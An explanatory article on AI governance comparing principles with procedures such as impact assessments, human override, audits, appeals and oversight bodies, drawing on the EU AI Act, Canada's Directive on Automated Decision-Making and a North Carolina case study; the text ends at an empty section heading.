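# Principles and procedures in AI governance: audits, human override, appeals and oversight bodies

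## What principles and procedures are in AI governance

AI governance is the rules, institutions and practices through which governments, companies and other organisations try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it consists of principles. A principle is a stated value or norm, such as fairness or human control, that an AI system or its makers should respect, with no set way of applying it. Governance also includes procedural mechanisms, sets of steps that give named people the power to examine, stop, change or reverse what an AI system does.

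A principle sets a standard, while a procedure specifies who must do what, and by when. Suppose an employer receives 3,000 applications for a few dozen posts and buys software that scores each one out of 100. Applicants who score under 60 get a rejection by email. "Treat applicants fairly" is a principle. The employer can sincerely adopt it and still have nothing to offer a rejected applicant who thinks the score is wrong, because nobody in particular has to act by any particular date. "A named person must review each rejection on request within 30 days" is a procedure. It tells the applicant whom to write to and when to expect an answer, and it lets an outsider check later whether the review took place. The principle is still needed, because the reviewer must have some idea of what a fair rejection looks like.

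Rejections like these are automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that software makes or shapes so strongly that a human adds little. The company that develops the scoring software is its provider, and the employer that uses it on people is its deployer. Only the provider knows how the software works, while the applications and the power to hire rest with the deployer.

### Where people can intervene

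The first check is an impact assessment, done before the software scores anyone, in which the employer estimates what harm the system could do and what safeguards it needs. The employer might find that the software marks down gaps in a CV, which would hurt parents and people who have been ill. It could then insist on a change or drop the purchase.

Once the software is in use, a recruiter can override it, which means rejecting or replacing its output. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. A junior recruiter who has to clear 300 applications by the evening, and sees the scores but not the applications themselves, lacks at least the information and the time.

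People often describe the recruiter's role as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop", and often confuse the two. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by asking what would happen if the human did nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until the person acts. With a human on the loop, the system carries on by itself while the person watches and can step in. A recruiter is in the loop if each rejection email waits for them to press "confirm", and on the loop if the emails go out at midnight unless someone pulls them from the queue. The two set-ups can look almost the same on a screen, but if the recruiter is off sick, applicants hear nothing under the first and are all rejected under the second.

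Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate, even if it has become routine. They classify periodic review, such as a weekly look through the logs, as on the loop, but note that a reviewer who looks after the emails have gone out can only improve later decisions. Neither label indicates how carefully the human looks, and a recruiter in the loop may press "confirm" 300 times without reading.

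One reason for that is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A recruiter who sees a score of 41 beside a strong application may start looking for a weakness to explain the score. This can happen in both arrangements because the software usually gives its output before the person has made a judgment.

Two further mechanisms, audits and appeals, apply after decisions have been issued. An audit examines a system or organisation against a stated standard and ends in a report. An auditor could compare a year of scores to see how often the software rejected equally qualified men and women, a pattern that no single applicant could see. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), a proposal for audits of automated buildings, power and transport, describes auditing as having moved from research practice to regulatory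 expectation. An appeal concerns a single case. The applicant who scored 58 asks for a review, and someone with the power to change the result carries it out. Appeals help only people who know they can appeal and do so.

An oversight body may supervise all of this. It is a standing group, inside or outside the organisation, that examines how the organisation uses or develops AI. For the employer, it could be a public regulator or an internal committee that reads the audit reports and can suspend the software. Companies that build the most capable AI models pose a related problem on a larger scale, which is often whether outsiders can examine the developer itself. In those cases there may be no individual decision to appeal.

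### What makes an organisation accountable

An organisation can easily have several of these mechanisms and still hold nobody to account. Accountability is a popular but vague term, and Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) proposed defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

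In the hiring example, the employer is the actor, and the forum could be a regulator, a court or a works council. Accountability has three stages. First, the employer tells the forum what the software did and why. The forum then questions the employer, and may challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum makes a judgement, which can have consequences such as a fine, an order to stop or bad publicity.

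Bovens's definition excludes transparency alone. An employer that publishes its average scores on a website is being transparent, but no particular forum has to examine what it publishes. The definition also excludes participation, such as consulting applicants' groups before buying the software, because participation feeds into a decision, whereas accountability concerns conduct that has already occurred.

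Scholars have disputed whether the last stage belongs in the definition, since some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment, even if no sanction is imposed. He chose the softer word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings and rely on parliament to press the minister. Similarly, an AI audit that reports biased scores changes little unless it reaches someone who can make the employer act on it.

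Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied these conditions to existing arrangements for governing AI. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost rated accountability there as "strained" because trade secrecy hides the tool's workings from outsiders, and neither the developer nor the court system has to justify errors before any structured forum. Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI as "strong". Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees debate it in public, and the agency can order a recall or withdraw authorisation. These are one analyst's ratings, but they show that the definition can help trace weak accountability to institutions rather than to complex technology, since COMPAS is the simpler technology but has the weaker accountability.

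### How principles multiplied

Accountability was one of many values in the AI guidelines that organisations began to publish in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for documents with ethical principles for AI and found 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, also counted "at least 84" public and private initiatives and argued that AI development lacked the institutions to put their principles into practice.

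The 84 documents shared much of their vocabulary. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility, a category that included accountability, in 60. No principle appeared in all of them. Jobin and colleagues also found that the writers meant different things by the same words and made different recommendations based on them. The category of justice and fairness included "bias" and "equality", but also "remedy", "redress", "challenge" and "reversibility". A company that promised unbiased software and a campaign group that wanted a right to contest the software's results could therefore both count as supporters of fairness. Proposals also varied by type of organisation, with audits proposed mainly by data protection offices and non-profit organisations, and technical solutions mostly by the private sector.

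Later reviewers found more documents and similar problems. In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) gathered 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 recurring principles, but judged that most of the documents were non-binding and treated practical application superficially. They cite an earlier review's example of how differently documents can treat the principle of privacy. A 2018 Chinese white paper discussed using AI to gather more information than people had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper called for teaching the public enough to consent effectively.

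*Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) assembled 436 charters and manifestos. Each team used its own rules for what to include, so the counts of 84, 200 and 436 do not measure growth. The 436 is also an undercount, because the paper left out binding documents, anything not in English and anything that no earlier review had cited. Companies seem to be issuing new principles more slowly. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation that assesses large companies, found nine that reported AI principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 the year before.

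### How laws began to require procedures

Some of the principles directly shaped law. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". Stix (2021) recounts in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the Commission then based the legal duties it proposed for high-risk systems on those seven requirements. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a similar influence through its own AI principles. These have 47 adherents and are not binding, but the EU took its legal definition of an AI system from the OECD, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

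Whether a text is binding is separate from whether it sets out a procedure, though. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI binds the states that ratify it, but its obligations are principles, and each state must work out how to implement them domestically. An employer, by contrast, can promise a 30-day review that no law requires.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found no AI-related laws among the G20 countries in 2016. By the end of 2025, its country totals added up to 96, including 25 in the United States and 17 in South Korea. These laws cover subjects ranging from research promotion to intimate deepfakes, so the totals do not measure how many people gained a right to have a decision reviewed.

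Two EU laws come up repeatedly in this field. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and governs what organisations may do with personal data. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, which may well include rejecting a job applicant.

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and sets a long list of duties for "high-risk" systems, including a duty to make human oversight possible. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit, as the National Law Review notes, so the hiring software belongs there. Annex I covers products, such as medical devices, that already fall under EU safety law and may contain AI.

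The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as reasons the late arrival of technical standards and the delay in setting up national authorities. The main dates are now these:

| Date | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
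| 2 February 2025 | First bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union exempts a high-risk system from its high-risk duties if the system reaches the market before those duties begin to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A private employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2029 that is exempt from all the high-risk duties, provided the provider had sold the first copy by the start of December 2027 and had not significantly changed the design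 since. The GDPR would still apply to the software.

### Process measures and outcome measures

Governance mechanisms need to be evaluated, whether they come from a law or a company's own promise. Process measures record whether people carried out a procedure, and outcome measures show whether it reduced errors or harm.

Some assessments look only at what exists on paper. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades policies on a five-step scale, from no mention of override to clear, accessible mechanisms for every relevant scenario. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) has a checklist for organisations, with items such as whether humans can pause, override or reverse automated decisions. Both are more demanding than a bare principle, but an organisation could satisfy the checklist item without anyone ever having overridden a decision. Counting laws has the same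 weakness. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half of its twenty jurisdictions had no binding law on general-purpose AI, and concluded that the number of governance instruments is a poor guide to their reach.

The two measures can be far apart. Suppose the hiring software rejects 2,400 of the 3,000 applicants, 240 of them by mistake. A hundred rejected applicants ask for a review, including 20 who were wrongly rejected. A recruiter completes all 100 reviews within 30 days, so the process measure is 100%. But the recruiter mostly defers to the software's score and reverses only five of the 20 wrongful rejections. The procedure has corrected five of the 240 mistakes, or about 2%.

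The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change, is 5% here. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the rate would also be 5% if the software had made only five mistakes among the hundred and the recruiter had caught them all.

Process measures are far more common, mostly for practical reasons. The employer can count reviews from its own records, but to count mistakes it would have to know which of the 2,400 people would have done the job well, and it never sees them do it. It can partly make up for this by asking a second recruiter to judge a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the scores.

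## The argument over whether principles need procedures

The argument that AI principles need procedures is roughly that a principle such as fairness has several reasonable readings, so somebody has to choose one before applying it to a case. The people who choose usually work for the organisation that the principle should restrain, and some readings burden that organisation less than others. If they pick a less burdensome reading, or ignore the principle, their decision stands unless somebody else can examine and change it. People affected by an AI system can therefore rely on a principle only where a procedure gives someone that power.

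This argument makes procedures necessary. It leaves open whether they are sufficient, and which ones work.

### The comparison with medicine

In 2019, Mittelstadt defended most of these premises by comparing AI development with medicine. AI guidelines had come to resemble medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for example, had proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which are close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacked four things that help principles work in medicine: common aims, professional norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Some of these gaps have since narrowed more than others.

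Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer's main duties are to its shareholders, and the client who buys a system may want something quite different from the person it scores. Medicine also faces commercial pressures, since hospitals have budgets and private companies develop many drugs, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' welfare and that AI developers faced nothing equivalent. The difference largely remains in 2026. The AI Act gives providers and deployers many duties, but it does not require them to put a job applicant's interests ahead of their own.

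Medicine has also had a long time to work out what good conduct means. The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847 and has since made it highly detailed. Some of the field's most important rules followed atrocities and abuses. Nazi experiments on human beings led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, helped prompt the Belmont Report of 1978. Mittelstadt found the codes of two large computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, short and theoretical by comparison. In most countries, a doctor guilty of serious misconduct can lose the licence to practise, but a programmer whom the ACM expels can still work as a programmer. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, but the AI Act regulates systems and the organisations that supply and use them, and does not license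 individual developers.

Methods for putting principles into practice have multiplied, but few have much evidence behind them. In *Accountability in AI*, Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) cite a 2020 list of more than 100 sources of tools and techniques, from checklists to visualisation software, but call such tools immature. More recently, developers have begun to include rules that match ethical principles in the standing instructions for AI coding agents, which write and change software with varying degrees of supervision. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) classified 40,079 instruction files from 8,893 open-source projects and found statements matching an ethical principle in 39.4% of the files. Accountability appeared mainly as a procedural rule requiring human approval.

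Some of these rules may simply be good engineering, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and whether the agents obey them remains untested. The files also offer a hint about common aims, since most of the statements concern developers and others who work on the project. They mention users of the finished software less often, and society at large rarely.

Accountability has changed most, at least in law. Outside areas such as data protection, Mittelstadt found nothing in AI comparable to malpractice law or medical boards. The AI Act now allows authorities to fine companies, but its high-risk duties were postponed and do not yet apply. Rules already in force may also go unimplemented. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 US federal AI requirements.

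Governments and companies can use procedures to set up methods and accountability, but not to create a shared aim or a long professional tradition. The comparison with medicine therefore supports the case for procedures, but it also gives some reason to expect less from them in AI than in medicine. Medicine's record with principles is mixed, as Mittelstadt concedes.

### Conflict, fair hearing and disagreement

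Other arguments for procedures do not depend on how closely developers resemble doctors. One is that principles can conflict. Suppose an employer wants to check whether its hiring software rejects disabled applicants unusually often. Fairness is a reason to ask applicants about their disabilities, and privacy is a reason not to. A list containing both principles does not settle which should take priority or who decides.

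Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, criticise ethics codes for failing to acknowledge such conflicts. The codes that do acknowledge them offer little guidance beyond asking an ethics expert. Yeung and colleagues prefer human rights law because it includes a method for resolving conflicts. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but permits restrictions that are prescribed by law, serve a listed purpose, such as protecting other people's reputations, and go no further than necessary. Courts apply these tests to individual complaints, and their rulings guide later cases.

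By the same reasoning, the employer would ask whether it could detect bias less intrusively, perhaps through a voluntary survey kept separate from the applications. The Convention binds states, so it would mostly apply to a private employer through national law. But human rights are principles too, and they have institutions that decide what they require when they conflict. AI codes tend to leave out such institutions.

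A different argument concerns how people react to decisions. The psychologist Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice suggests that people care about how an authority treats them as well as whether they win. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) applies this work to AI. People accept decisions more readily, even unfavorable ones, when the authority gives them reasons they can understand and shows that it is neutral, respectful and willing to hear them. A rejected applicant who gets an explanation and a chance to reply may therefore accept the decision even if it isn't reversed.

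A 2019 poll for the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life supports the same conclusion, although it covered government in general rather than decisions respondents had received. Percy and colleagues report that people who lacked confidence in the government to use AI ethically outnumbered those who had it by 22 percentage points. The changes most likely to raise confidence were a human with the final say, a right of appeal to a human, and confirmed accuracy together with easy-to-understand explanations.

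A hearing can make people accept wrong decisions as well as right ones, which weakens this argument. Their acceptance is valuable, but it is poor evidence that a system works. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that "induced acceptance" and acceptance through ignorance undermine an authority's duty to answer to the public.

Reasonable people also disagree about which outcomes are fair. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin built a framework for this problem in health care, where a fund that cannot pay for everything may have to choose between an expensive drug for a few patients and a cheap one for many. The bioethicist Rid notes that Daniels's theory of justice explains why health has special moral importance but gives little practical guidance when resources are especially scarce. Daniels and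 Sabin therefore turned to process. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of health-care purchasers in England, they started from the premise that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles.

They called the framework "accountability for reasonableness". *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out its four conditions:

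- Relevance: decisions rest on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant in the context.
- Publicity: the public has access to the decisions and the reasons for them.
- Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise it in the light of what they say.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other conditions hold.

These conditions would require the employer to publish what the score takes into account, defend each factor as relevant to the job, and hear objections to the scoring method as well as to individual results. Somebody would have to check that it did so. However, the conditions fit hiring imperfectly. Members of a health fund share a budget, and a patient who loses out this year may benefit next year, but a rejected applicant has no such stake in the employer's success.

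### Why old procedures may fail

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that governments could not simply apply their existing procedures to software. In US law, due process generally entitles people to notice and a hearing when the government takes away something like a welfare benefit. Automation can make both useless even when the government still provides them. A notice does little good if it does not explain the decision, and Citron found that hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Programmers also change the rules when they translate them into code, in ways that the public, elected officials and the courts cannot review.

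US courts usually use a cost-benefit test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, to decide how much process a person should get. Citron argued that the test suits software badly, because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost while the benefits build up over many cases. Suppose it costs $200,000 to find out how a benefits system reaches its results, and each wrongful refusal costs a claimant $2,000. The inspection would cost 100 times the amount at stake in a single hearing, but if the same fault has produced 1,000 wrongful refusals, it would cost a tenth of the $2 million that claimants have lost.

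Citron proposed "technological due process", which would partly replace contests between a claimant and an agency with an inquisitorial form of quality control. Officials would investigate the system itself instead of waiting for each claimant to discover its faults. If Citron was right, the case for procedures needs qualifying, because procedures that protected people from officials' mistakes may not protect them from errors in code.

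### Whether a code of ethics changes what developers do

Much of the case for procedures assumes that principles alone have little effect on behaviour. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that strong ethical standards were central to the company's culture. The rest learned that the ACM code was central to it, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most based on posts in an online forum for programmers, and for each chose one of two actions or "unsure".

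Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal ("Dieselgate"), in which software kept certain diesel cars' pollution within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. In that dilemma, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that would cheat a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

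The result is weaker than it sounds. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM code adds to a general statement about ethics. The groups were also small, and a larger study might have found an effect. In a dilemma about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students with the code picked the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 without it. The professionals leaned the same way, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants also reported only what they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work.

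Nineteen of the students mentioned Dieselgate by name, and none of them would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about real consequences might influence developers more than a code of ethics. The comparison was not randomised, though, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

Research on codes in other fields has had mixed results. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites gives the most support to the case for procedures. It found that a code had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations built it into their culture and actively enforced it.

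In a later experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) examined algorithms that about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them from a university training course, wrote to predict people's mathematical ability from details on a job application. Some engineers received sound training data, while the others received data that left out some kinds of people, a common flaw in practice. Among those with the flawed data, one group got no help, another got a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and a third got the reminder plus a jargon-free guide to correcting the flaw.

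The reminder improved accuracy, mainly by making the errors less scattered. It did little about bias, the tendency to err in a particular direction. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and overall the algorithms from engineers given the guide were worse than those from engineers given only the reminder. Biased predictions came mainly from the data. An employer that wants fairer software might therefore get more from a rule about data quality than from another statement of values.

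Neither experiment included a required review by someone who could reject the work. The results give some reason to doubt that principles are enough, but no direct evidence that a procedure would have worked better.

### Objections to relying on procedures

A reviewer who opens a rejected application needs to know what counts as a mistake. Suppose the software gives low scores to people with career breaks, and that such people do leave their jobs slightly sooner on average. A reviewer who thinks a fair score is an accurate prediction will uphold the rejection, while one who thinks it is unfair to penalise people for having raised children will reverse it. Both have followed the procedure. *The ethical canary*, a paper on setting priorities in health care, makes a similar objection to Daniels and Sabin. Their process requires "relevant" reasons, but nobody can say which reasons are relevant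 without taking a position on substance. People also disagree about what makes a procedure fair.

Defenders of procedures can accept most of this, since they don't have to reject principles. A procedure can bring the disagreement into the open and settle it for the time being. If both reviewers must give written reasons, someone can see that they are applying different standards, choose one and require later reviewers to follow it. Human rights courts have built up their case law in a similar way. People can still dispute who should have that authority, and a poor choice of standard will spread the same error to every later case.

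Principles can also guide people in cases that a procedure's writers did not foresee. The rule that a person must review every rejection on request would fail if the software stopped rejecting applicants and left them "on hold" indefinitely. There would be no rejection to review, but anyone who took fairness seriously would see the problem. Mittelstadt notes that people often follow codes in letter rather than spirit, or treat them as checklists, and the same can happen with procedures. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that engineers should deliberate about ethical questions as they build software, because this may lead to sounder decisions.

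One reply is to write procedures with broader triggers, so that an applicant could complain about any treatment that seemed unfair, including silence. Daniels and Sabin's appeals condition similarly allows people to raise new considerations. Deliberation can also become a procedure if a team has to hold the discussion and someone has to act on the outcome. But people need a principle to apply a trigger as broad as "unfair", so this objection succeeds against anyone who would replace principles with rules.

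Another objection to procedures is their cost. Mittelstadt points out that consulting affected people, employing an ethicist and resolving disagreements all take time and money, and that companies may drop ethical considerations when they conflict with commercial incentives. Percy and colleagues add that regulation can entrench large companies, which can best afford to comply. The usual answer is that errors also do harm, and that the harm falls on people who had no say in the budget. Organisations can also spend more where the stakes are higher. Connecticut's AI report recommended concentrating resources on the systems that most affect individual rights. This is a good answer to the claim that procedures are wasteful in general, but it does not help an agency that has no reviewers, where a right to review may just mean a long wait.

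The most uncomfortable objection to procedures is that they can make a bad system look respectable. Critics first made this charge against principles, calling the practice "ethics washing". Yeung and colleagues complained that industry codes assume companies can be trusted to write suitable norms and follow them, with almost no discussion of enforcement. Mittelstadt observed that developers give up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations, and that signing can immediately improve their reputation.

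A company can use procedures in the same way. The employer might buy software that rates applicants' honesty from photographs of their faces, then set up a prompt and courteous appeals service. Each successful appeal would correct one rating, but having the service would make rating faces seem legitimate. Similarly, some social media companies have created appeals and court-like review bodies, which Abiri argues can improve how a company moderates speech but do not justify its having so much power over speech. Even official schemes can stop at compliance. Gaikwad and colleagues note that New York City's bias audits did so, leaving other mechanisms to remedy any problems.

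The best reply is that some procedures can end with a refusal. An impact assessment could stop the employer from buying the face-rating software, if the assessors have the power to reject it. Lawmakers can also ban a practice that is bad enough, as the AI Act does in a few cases. But a ban requires a judgement about what is wrong with the practice, which no appeals process can supply.

### Duties and rights in North Carolina

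Gaikwad and colleagues looked for a version of this problem in a state government. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state, five before the release of its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. AI models did part of the coding, and human reviewers checked it.

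Their central distinction is between an agency's duty and a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework directs agencies to notify people whom their use of AI may affect. It also states that it creates no enforceable right against the state. If an agency fails to notify a benefits claimant, its superiors can object, but the claimant cannot use the framework to make it comply. The position for such a claimant in September 2026 was as follows:

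| Source | What it offers a benefits claimant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Use Framework, August 2025 | Notice that the agency owes but the claimant cannot enforce | In effect |
| Executive Order No. 24, September 2025 | No AI-specific notice or challenge; agencies set up oversight teams | In effect |
| AI roadmap, July 2026 | Disclosure, a feedback channel and a human final decision | Advisory |
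| Existing public assistance law | County hearing, state hearing and judicial review | In effect |

Claimants could appeal against a refusal whether or not the agency had used AI. But those who do not know that AI played a part have little reason to question its role, so the lack of a right to notice weakens their right to appeal.

Gaikwad and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to the division of powers between the executive and the legislature. The executive can order agencies to list their AI systems, but only the legislature can create new rights that people can enforce in court, and two relevant bills had stalled there. Staffing also played a part, because agencies can compile a list within existing office routines, while a complaints process with real authority needs new staff and legal standing. One council member said that the strategic roadmap contains recommendations, while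 the budget contains mandates.

Duties that rest on executive instructions can also disappear quickly. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal for certain uses of AI. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped the notice and opt-out requirements. A statute is usually harder to undo, but it doesn't necessarily let individuals sue. Colorado's replacement AI law, for example, leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

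The study's main hypothesis, "legitimacy before protection", is that lists of AI systems and a published plan may increase public trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision. Legislators may then conclude that the problem is under control. Gaikwad and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this happens. They interviewed nine officials and no residents, and had only one report from each of the other 18 states. The record also fits the simpler explanations that North Carolina is adding protections in a planned order or putting them off.

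The roadmap's deadlines offer a test. If the state is following a planned order, the feedback channel due in December 2026 should identify who receives complaints and what they can do about them. The disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions, due in March 2027, should reach claimants and link to an appeal. If the state is putting protections off, officials will probably just restate their commitments. If the legitimacy-before-protection hypothesis is right, officials will cite the roadmap or public dashboards as proof that people are protected, or as a reason to wait. Such statements would be only part of the evidence, because the hypothesis also requires that public trust has risen. Measuring that would mean asking residents.

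## Impact assessments before a system is used

An impact assessment can turn a vague principle into a specific duty before a system is used. A benefits office cannot tell from the principle that humans should stay in control whether an officer must decide every application or only check a sample. The office can determine this from an assessment that grades the possible harm, if each grade carries a required level of human involvement.

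Impact assessments come from environmental law, which often requires builders to study the effects of a road or dam before starting work. Reisman and colleagues proposed a version for algorithms in 2018, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and Canada made it compulsory for federal institutions in 2019. Canada also publishes its scoring rules, so outsiders can see how a department's answers determine its duties.

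### Which systems Canada covers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to software that makes or supports an administrative decision, which is one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only score or summarise an application for an officer who then decides, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an officer make the final decision. In this respect, the directive is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. It also covers software that does not use AI, but not a program that merely applies a legal age limit, because such a program replaces nobody's judgement.

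The larger gaps are in which institutions and systems the directive covers. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and has its own founding law. It also leaves out national security systems, though the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them.

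### How answers become a score

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that, in its May 2026 version, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system it built. The department must publish the second completed questionnaire.

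The risk questions produce the raw impact score, which can reach 169. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists risk questions such as whether the algorithm will be hard to explain, whether the effects of a decision are reversible and how long those effects could last. The mitigation questions produce a separate score of up to 77 and cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes keeping an audit trail and having a process for challenging decisions.

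The mitigation score matters only if it reaches 80% of its maximum:

- Below 80%, the final score (which the tool calls the "current score") equals the raw impact score.
- At 80% or above, the final score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% and above.

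Suppose a federal department wants software to decide applications for a housing supplement. A wrongful refusal could cost a family its home, so the system scores heavily on impact. It also draws personal information from several sources, which adds points for data. The scores in the last column are invented:

| Risk area | Maximum | Housing system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
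| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 36 |
| Data | 55 | 31 |
| Total | 169 | 98 |

The raw score of 98 is 58% of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III. But the department has consulted tenants' groups, checked its data and planned a complaints process. These and other measures earn it 64 of the 77 mitigation points, or 83%, so it can take 15% off the raw score. That leaves 83.3 points, or 49% of the maximum, which moves the system down to Level II.

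The threshold is 80 per cent of 77 points, or 61.6, so a department with 62 mitigation points gets the whole deduction and one with 61 gets none. Under the published ranges, the deduction moves any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

### What each level requires

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The main requirements below follow the changes it had proposed the previous November, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

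| Level | Outside experts | Final decision | Explanation | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Software may decide | General account of how the system works | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | At least one | Software may decide | Individual reasons for a refusal | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | At least one | A human must decide | Individual reasons for a refusal | Deputy head of the department |
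| IV | At least two | A human must decide | Individual reasons for a refusal | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The most important difference is between Levels II and III. At Level II the housing software could refuse applications by itself, while staff monitored its quality and could override it, but at Level III an officer would have to make each final decision. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set the same boundary. *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts a US risk framework for Canada, also lists human decision authority as a requirement for Levels III and IV.

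The department in the example has therefore removed the need for a human decision by doing other things well. Some of those things, such as using better data, may reduce wrongful refusals. Others, such as protecting applicants' privacy, are valuable but do little for a family that the software has wrongly refused. Both kinds of measure count equally towards lowering the level under the formula. Requiring an officer to decide would not guarantee better decisions either, since the officer might just accept the software's recommendation.

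The 2023 text did not require departments to tell people about a Level I system, but the 2024 proposal called for a plain-language notice at every level. At higher levels, the notice would also direct people to the published explanation of the system.

Every department must tell people how they can challenge a decision, whatever the system's impact level. The 2024 proposal added that the options should be timely, effective and easy to reach. The duty mostly concerns routes that already exist. A high score leads to more reviewers and more senior approval, but it does not create a new tribunal for people the software refuses.

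The 2024 proposal also required departments to record complaints and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct faults. For instance, if officers overrode the housing software in a third of cases involving shared tenancies, the department would have a reason to reopen the assessment.

### The European and American versions

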